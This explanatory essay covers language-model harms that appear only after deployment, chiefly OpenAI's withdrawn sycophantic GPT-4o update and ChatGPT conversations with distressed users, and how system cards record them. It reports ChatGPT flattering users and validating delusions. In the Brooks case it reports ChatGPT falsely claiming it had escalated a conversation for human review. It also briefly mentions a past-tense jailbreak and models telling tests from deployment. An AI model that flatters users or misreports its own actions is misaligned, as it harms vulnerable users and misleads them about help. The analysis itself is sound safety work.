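# Harms of language models that appear only after deployment, and how documentation can keep up with them

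## Language models, applications, harms and documents

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on a very large body of writing until the function predicts the next word well. The same model can answer a question about tax, draft a letter or summarise a medical record, so its developer has no complete list of its uses. Developers commonly test a model before release and publish a document about the results. But some harms become apparent only when people use the model in real applications, and these are missing from the document unless somebody revises it.

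### From training to retirement

A language model first learns to predict the next word. In post-training, the developer (the organisation that trains and releases the model) then uses example answers and human ratings to train it to follow instructions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that the aim of predicting words only partly aligns with the aim of giving accurate, helpful answers. Pre-release tests are any evaluations that take place after training and before users get access. Deployment lasts from release until the developer retires the model. During this period, people use the model and the developer may update it.

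Most people use a language model through an application, such as a chat window, a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. The deployer is the organisation that builds a model into an application and offers it to users. It typically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see) and perhaps filters, a search function or company records. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Klarna, whose assistant runs on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's Copilot. One company can both supply and deploy a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer may also train the model further on its own material, which produces a derived model; the original is then its base model. According to Raman and colleagues, the supplier can only partly foresee how the model will later be modified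 and used, and the deployer may not fully anticipate what the application will do.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety work needs to distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. A hazard is a possible source of damage, a harm is the damage done, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses a swimming pool as one illustration. The pool is a hazard, and a non-swimmer drowning in deep water is a harm. A fence and a lifeguard lower the risk without removing the hazard.

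For a language model, the hazard might be a tendency to produce false statements. Derczynski and colleagues note that false information may pose a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing fiction. Because the risk can differ even when the model is the same, developers can measure a hazard in the laboratory, but to estimate the risk they also need to know who will use the model, for what, and with what protection around it. An incident is a recorded event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

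### Model cards and system cards

The model card, the standard short document on a model, predates the era of chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with this record of one or two pages. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It should give results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex together, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

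Harms discovered in use were one reason for the proposal. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues note that these kinds of errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had reported them. They also give an example from car safety, where testers began to use dummies modelled on a typical woman's body only once studies of actual side-on collisions had shown that women had a higher risk of serious head injury than men.

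They proposed better testing and fuller disclosure at release. The two example cards in the paper describe a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Each has one narrow task, so a developer can list its intended and out-of-scope uses fairly easily. This is much harder for a model that people use for almost anything. The template includes a version and a date, partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. None of its nine sections is specifically for recording harms found after release, though the caveats section could hold them.

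A system card is a longer document that covers a model together with its safeguards and the product around it, and developers usually publish it at release. It can describe filters and usage rules that a model card would omit. Both types of card cover a single model or product. Derczynski and colleagues considered this too narrow for risks that many models share, so they proposed the Risk Card, which documents one risk across models.

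### Why tests before release miss some harms

A harm can escape pre-release tests for at least five reasons, and more than one may apply to the same harm.

- The harm depends on the setting of use. In a study of medical advice that the University of Oxford summarised, participants often did not know what information the models needed, a difficulty that does not arise with an exam question that already contains the relevant facts.
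- The harm builds up over long or repeated use. One flattering reply may do nothing, while months of them could wear down a user's own judgement, and a test made of single questions cannot pick that up.
- The harm is rare. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will usually be absent from a test of 10,000 and will still reach many people through a popular product.
- The harm affects people whom the testers did not represent. Automatic speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, as Raman and colleagues note, and a test panel without such speakers would give no sign of the problem.
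- The system changed after testing. A deployer may retrain a tested model to sound friendlier, or the developer may make a silent update, a change in behaviour that nobody publicly ties to a named version and date.

Better tests would help with some of these harms. Testers can recruit a broader panel and hold longer conversations. However, Bengio and colleagues report that little research has followed people over sustained chatbot use, so testers have few findings to build on. A change after testing requires a new test, which can happen only if someone knows about the change.

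*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares harms that appear only after deployment to unexpected side effects and off-label uses of drugs, which are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, especially in populations under-tested in trials. The paper still favours early testing, because problems found early are easier to fix, but it considers monitoring after release necessary too. Findings from use can also improve later tests. After an American database of medical-device incidents showed failures linked to race, health officials used the results in new guidelines on who should take part in device trials before release.

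### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rarity is the one reason of the five that allows an exact calculation. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and that a tester draws n conversations independently from the same mix that users will later produce. Each conversation passes without the failure with probability 1 − p. All n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the test contains at least one failure is therefore

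1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 10,000, the formula gives about 9.5%, so roughly nine out of ten such tests would show no failures. If users then hold 100 million conversations, the expected number of failures is 100 million times p, or about 1,000.

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n test conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives the required test size. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 test conversations.

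| Test conversations (failure rate 1 in 100,000) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |

The same calculation shows how reassuring a test with no failures should be. If n conversations contain no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million conversations.

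These figures are optimistic in assuming that test conversations resemble real ones, which the other four reasons give grounds to doubt, and that anyone who sees a failure will recognise it. But they also assume random sampling, which understates what testers can find. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail, and a skilled red team can find in an afternoon what random sampling would miss for months. This does not mean that a red team can estimate how often the failure will occur in ordinary use, and a fruitless search is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues stress that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. They cite an experiment in which researchers got past a model's safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

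### The evaluation gap and two studies behind it

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves in the world. They argue that many benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut. They also argue that models have so many possible uses that it is very difficult to design tests for every way they could fail, and that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Their central claim is that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in use. They describe two studies as evidence, but the original papers support slightly different claims from the ones in Bengio and colleagues' summary.

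One of them concerns models trained to sound warm. The safety report cites the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five existing models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked each original model and its warm version the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

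The warm versions made more errors in all four areas. Both versions of the paper and the later safety report put the increase at 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages in the *Nature* version are lower, at 7.43 points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. On two other benchmarks, covering broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm versions scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, rather than retraining itself.

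Bengio and colleagues take the study to imply that "some harms surface only during deployment". That goes further than the experiment, in which researchers found the errors in a laboratory and no members of the public used the warm models. The question sets on which the warm models did worse are popular among developers, and the gap appeared even when no feelings or beliefs were added to the questions. A deployer who retrained a model for warmth and checked only broad knowledge and mathematics would have missed the damage, but rerunning a wider set of tests would have caught at least part of it before release. The study is therefore good evidence about changes made after testing and about the effect of users' emotions, which ordinary tests leave out, but weaker evidence that nobody could have known of the harms in advance.

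The safety report's account of the medical study needs a larger correction. According to the report, models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, is a 2025 preprint by Meenesh Bhimani and colleagues. It evaluates an automated telephone agent for patient education, follow-up calls and administrative work, sold by Hippocratic AI, where Bhimani is chief medical officer. The company engaged 6,234 licensed American nurses and physicians to talk to the agent and flag errors. Nurses on its staff reviewed the flagged calls first, and physicians ruled on them where necessary.

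The callers in Hippocratic AI's study were professional testers. The company's announcement, *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, counts 307,038 "test calls" separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. A later paper on the same product, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), gives slightly different totals and places the testing before real-world deployment. The study was therefore a very large pre-release test, and it shows how much such a test can find. Over four versions of the agent, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%. The company was testing its own product and published these results alongside a product launch.

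The formula for rare failures helps interpret that last zero. If they all tested the same version, some 307,000 calls would give about a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100,000 calls, but these calls covered four versions. If each version received an equal share, about 77,000 calls, the chance falls to 54%, and a clean result would rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 26,000. At that rate, 1.85 million patient calls would contain about 70 cases. The estimate also assumes that test calls resemble patients' calls, which is doubtful because a nurse knows which details matter to a clinician and the participants in the Oxford study often did not.

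## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, for instance with answers that look better to the people rating them without being better. Unlike politeness, sycophancy changes the substance of an answer. A sycophantic model might call a weak business plan brilliant, or drop a correct claim as soon as the user objects. Ibrahim and colleagues measured one form of it by giving their warm models questions that contained a user's mistaken belief.

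OpenAI described the episode in a short post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the longer post, the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The faulty version therefore ran for four or five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

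Users quickly noticed the problem. Ynetnews, in *'We messed up'*, reported that one person told the chatbot they had stopped taking medication in favour of a spiritual journey, and the chatbot praised them. Such a reply is a hazard, but whether it led to harm depends on whether the person had really stopped their medication and was encouraged by the reply. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Neither post estimates how many conversations went wrong or whether anyone came to harm.

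### How training on approval produces flattery

According to its longer post, OpenAI trains an update by having the model write replies to a prompt, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

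The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT keeps about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI wrote this a few days after the event and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

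The general mechanism is easier to follow with an example.

1. A user asks what the model thinks of a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles. One possible reply praises the user's courage, and another points out that the costs do not add up.
2. The user rates the reply at once, by how it reads. Praise is pleasant, so on average it earns more thumbs-up. If the business fails a year later, no rating records the failure.
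3. Nobody has yet rated a reply that the model has only just written, so a reward signal built on past ratings has to act as a prediction of what users would like. It gives the praise a higher score.
4. Training makes praise more likely, and it does so across a great many prompts, including those where the user needed the criticism.

OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its first post, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

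A little algebra suggests how changes that are harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose that there are only two signals. The primary one scores the candid reply higher by an amount d, the ratings signal scores the flattering reply higher by an amount a, and the ratings signal has a share w of the total weight. The flattering reply then gets the higher total when w × a > (1 − w) × d, which means when

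w > d / (a + d).

If d = 0.2 and a = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.25 and one change raises it to 0.35. The candid reply stays ahead, and a test of that change finds nothing wrong. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.45, and training now favours flattery. These numbers are invented, OpenAI has not published its weights, and the real mix has many more signals. But the example fits OpenAI's description, in which the changes tipped the balance only when combined.

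The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the reversal. According to Pliny, the earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In its posts, OpenAI attributed the problem to training.

### The checks before release

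OpenAI ran four kinds of check on an update like this one, and its post of 2 May goes through them.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with staff who know the Model Spec well, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
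| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

Two heavier checks, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, are for frontier models and risky new products. Neither would be an obvious way to detect flattery, because the user in those tests is usually an attacker, while flattery puts ordinary users at risk when they ask for advice.

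No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but did not yet use this research when deciding whether to launch. Staff had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to choose between good scores and its testers' vague unease, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. Its rules made this outcome likely. A bad safety result could stop a launch, but OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception mostly to track overall progress, and it reviewed general behaviour even less formally. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He seems right about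 this launch, though that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often testers wrongly feel that a new version is slightly off, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved. A test that scored sycophancy would have given the testers a definite result to point to.

The A/B test seems the most realistic of the four. In such a test, some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their reactions. OpenAI measured those reactions partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the new version partly on thumbs-up data. If the training worked, the new version should get more thumbs-up ratings whether its answers had improved or only become more flattering. Side-by-side preferences have a similar weakness because users who choose between two replies also judge them immediately.

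A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose that 70% of ratings for the old version and 72% for the faulty one are thumbs-up. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 100,000 ratings each, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the gap in favor of the faulty version is ten standard errors. A larger test does help with rare failures, but sycophancy was common enough for users to notice it within days. The trial probably contained many examples of it, and OpenAI counted at least some of them as successes.

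### What OpenAI wrote down

On the day of the release, OpenAI added an entry on GPT-4o to its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes. The entry lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Altman announced on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) noted that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results, saying the improvements were difficult to quantify. A week later, OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that the release notes contained too little information. The update had a public date, but the model kept the name GPT-4o, and the notice did not warn users of the change they would encounter.

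A second entry, dated 29 April, records the reversal and attributes it to sycophancy. It links to the post of 2 May, so OpenAI must have added to the entry after 29 April. The 25 April entry still ends with OpenAI's hope that users will agree the model feels more intuitive and effective, and does not refer to the reversal.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) seems not to have been updated. In August 2026 its page still carried the original date, 8 August 2024, and the body of the card does not discuss sycophancy. The closest passage is about emotional reliance. It reports that early testers wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, in phrases such as "This is our last day together", and calls for study of the effects over longer periods. The card was also out of date by the April release because the model itself had changed. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality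 and helpfulness in ChatGPT after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and it did not classify these updates as big launches.

OpenAI can revise a system card after publishing it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a log of changes made in the four weeks after publication, including corrected results on a health benchmark. Readers who wanted to know about the fault in GPT-4o had to find the blog posts or release notes instead.

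In the post of 2 May, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates, but its release notes do this inconsistently. A June 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode has a section on known limitations. The entry of 22 January 2026 has none, although it describes a new system prompt meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone, which is close to the kind of change that went wrong in April 2025.

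### Sycophancy scores in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, a little over three months after the reversal, has a separate section on sycophancy. It reports an offline test in which OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also compared the fast version with GPT-4o on samples of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the fast version's replies to free users and 75% less prevalent in its replies to paying users.

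OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some of the improvement on the offline test may reflect training for what the test measures. The result from live traffic is better evidence on this point because the messages came from users rather than a prepared set, but it was preliminary, and OpenAI did not describe how it judged the replies. The baseline score of 0.145 belongs to the most recent GPT-4o at the time, which OpenAI had kept in service after the reversal. The card gives no score for the withdrawn version, so the size of the April fault remains unpublished.

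Restoring the old version evidently did not remove GPT-4o's tendency towards sycophancy. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the model was still OpenAI's highest-scoring for sycophancy when the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then it was also central to lawsuits over users' delusions and self-harm.

The public series of sycophancy scores does not continue for newer models. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's updated default models, lists a section on sycophancy. Both report on emotional reliance instead, using long simulated conversations with difficult users and counting the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 0.953 in July, and its August version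 scored 0.961. These scores cannot replace the missing ones, because a model could praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it, and its score would not fall. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, as it promised, but outsiders cannot tell from these two cards whether GPT-5.6 does better or worse than GPT-5.

### Whether the fault was foreseeable

On one reading, only deployment could have revealed this harm. OpenAI leans towards this view in parts of its longer post. It wrote that it cannot predict every issue, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle ones such as changes in tone. It also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. The fault arose from a combination of changes that had each passed inspection. It may have been worse for users with a long stored history,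 and short tests would not represent those users.

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the fault. Researchers had been studying sycophancy in language models since at least 2023. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it, and a critic quoted by Fortune the day before the reversal said the document had "an entire section" on the subject. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for this model, and then added a reward signal of a kind that the company said "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

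The offline sycophancy test in the GPT-5 card needed a fixed set of messages and a way to score the replies, so OpenAI could run it before the public used the new model. A similar test was possible before the April update, even if OpenAI learned what to test for from what happened that month. The Model Spec had already named the behaviour, and more than two years of public ChatGPT use had provided real messages to imitate. Such a test before 24 April would probably have shown at least that the new version was more sycophantic than the old one.

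The argument that some harms appear only after deployment is stronger for the consequences of a model's behavior than for the behavior itself. An offline test can measure how often a model praises someone for stopping their medication, but it cannot show how many people would ask, how many would believe the answer, or what they would do next.

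## ChatGPT users in mental distress

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. He got the idea from ChatGPT during a conversation that lasted nearly a month and ran to more than a million words. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update by then, but the March version it restored had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that Altman had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The harm to Brooks depended on how long the conversation lasted and who was having it.

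### The Brooks transcripts

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT had told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. Brooks later told OpenAI that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to alert the National Security Agency.

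When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later it described the conversation as marked for human review. ChatGPT had invented all of this, since it cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email.

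The false reports could also do harm, because a user who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team. After an automated screening message, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the legal or safety team. The next reply discussed hallucination and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again saw no sign that anyone had read them. The campaign group CCDH later tested OpenAI's reporting form for users in the European Union, posing as a 13-year-old girl. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of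 20 reports*, OpenAI answered only one of its reports.

OpenAI had software that could detect the problem. Adler found that the company's own safety tools "repeatedly" flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. In discussing the analysis, the marketing blog Winsome Marketing calls the fault over-validation, or affirming the user too much. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already used automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to find emotional cues in conversations. They considered the classifiers useful but imperfect.

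Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The evidence was in the conversations, but this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning in May and ignored it.

### Early warnings and the August statement

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before Brooks contacted it. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's staff had debated the underlying risk in 2020, when many users of Replika, a chatbot companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, tested the model on questions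 about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Nine of the people in those cases were hospitalized and three died.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Helping people when they need it most*, dated 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

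OpenAI did not explain the cause. One plausible reason is that a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so if hundreds of earlier replies accept a strange premise, the next one is likely to accept it too.

The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so they let through replies that they should have blocked. It added that its early safeguards focused on acute self-harm. If a user wrote happily that two nights without sleep had made them invincible and able to drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly reinforce it.

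### Estimates of how many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how often such conversations occur. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society was among those who converted the estimated shares into numbers of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, reported more than 900 million weekly users. The last column below shows how many people the same shares would represent with 900 million weekly users.

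| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide as well as explicit plans. One person can show several signs and so be counted in more than one row. At 800 million users, the number of people with at least one sign is therefore between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap. These are weekly figures, and the total over a year would be higher unless the same people showed signs every week.

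To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and then looked for matching conversations in real traffic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety team worked from a statistical sample. OpenAI called the result an initial analysis and warned that the numbers "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

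Most of the uncertainty arises because these conversations are rare. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a million tests will find 99 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flag 9,999 healthy ones.

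The same reasoning gives a formula for correcting a raw count. Let f be the share of users whom the system flags, r its recall, e the share of unaffected users whom it flags by mistake, and p the true share. The flags consist of real cases and errors, so f = r × p + e × (1 − p), and therefore

p = (f − e) / (r − e).

Suppose the system flags 0.07% of users and catches 70% of those in mental distress. If it never flags anyone by mistake, 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, are in distress. If it wrongly flags 0.035% of unaffected users, the estimate falls to 0.05%, or 400,000 people, and if it wrongly flags 0.06%, the estimate falls to about 114,000. The detection rate and the false-positive rates here are invented. OpenAI's post gives neither, and it doesn't explain whether 0.07% is a raw count or a corrected one. But the example shows that a false-positive rate below one in a thousand can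 change the estimate sevenfold.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a comparable estimate for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. This estimate cannot confirm OpenAI's, which counts users who show symptoms. But it suggests that serious cases are also rare on Claude, and that an average over all conversations hides where they are concentrated.

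### The addendum to the GPT-5 system card

On the day it published the estimates, OpenAI also updated the system card for its main model with the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The original card, from August, had mentioned that OpenAI was working on better tests for emotional distress, and the three-page addendum introduced two. The mental health test checks replies to users who may have delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

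OpenAI ran both tests on the 3 October update and, retrospectively, on the 15 August version. Other language models graded the replies against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that did not break them. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. Scores on two older self-harm tests also rose, from 0.874 to 0.933 for users who express intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for users who ask for instructions. Some other results in the addendum got slightly worse, including the rate of invented answers to factual questions, which rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

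The largest gains overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to get a low score. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed, that model scores zero and the other scores 90%. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, and the company cautioned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

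OpenAI's post reports two other measurements of the improvement. The company estimated how much undesirable replies fell in live traffic, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 difficult responses. The table shows the fall in undesirable replies by each method. The first column is calculated from the addendum's scores, except in the row for self-harm and suicide, which uses a separate automated score from the post. That score rose from 77% to 91%.

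| Area | Automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row. Part of the difference may come from their use of an older model, GPT-4o, for comparison. But OpenAI regarded GPT-4o as worse than GPT-5 in this area, so that choice should have made the improvement look larger. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, when random yes-or-no ratings would agree on 50%. Nobody has a very exact standard for a good reply to a person in crisis. Still, all three methods found an improvement, so the October model was probably better.

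The addendum did several things right as a correction. It named the problem, identified both versions by date, and reported a poor score for the older one that OpenAI could have withheld. OpenAI also kept using both new tests, reporting their results in the card for its next model, GPT-5.1.

The addendum also had gaps. It appeared about five months after Brooks's exchange and covered GPT-5, but he and Raine had used ChatGPT before GPT-5 existed. It identified no test as a long conversation, although OpenAI had named length as a weakness two months earlier. The accompanying post mentioned such a test and put the latest models' reliability in long conversations at over 95%. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared the two models that October, praised GPT-5's advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. In May 2026,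 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time.

Readers could also overlook the addendum because it was a separate file. Willison, who follows these documents closely, discovered it only through a reference in the GPT-5.1 card. He complained that the cards give "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names.

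### The lawsuits

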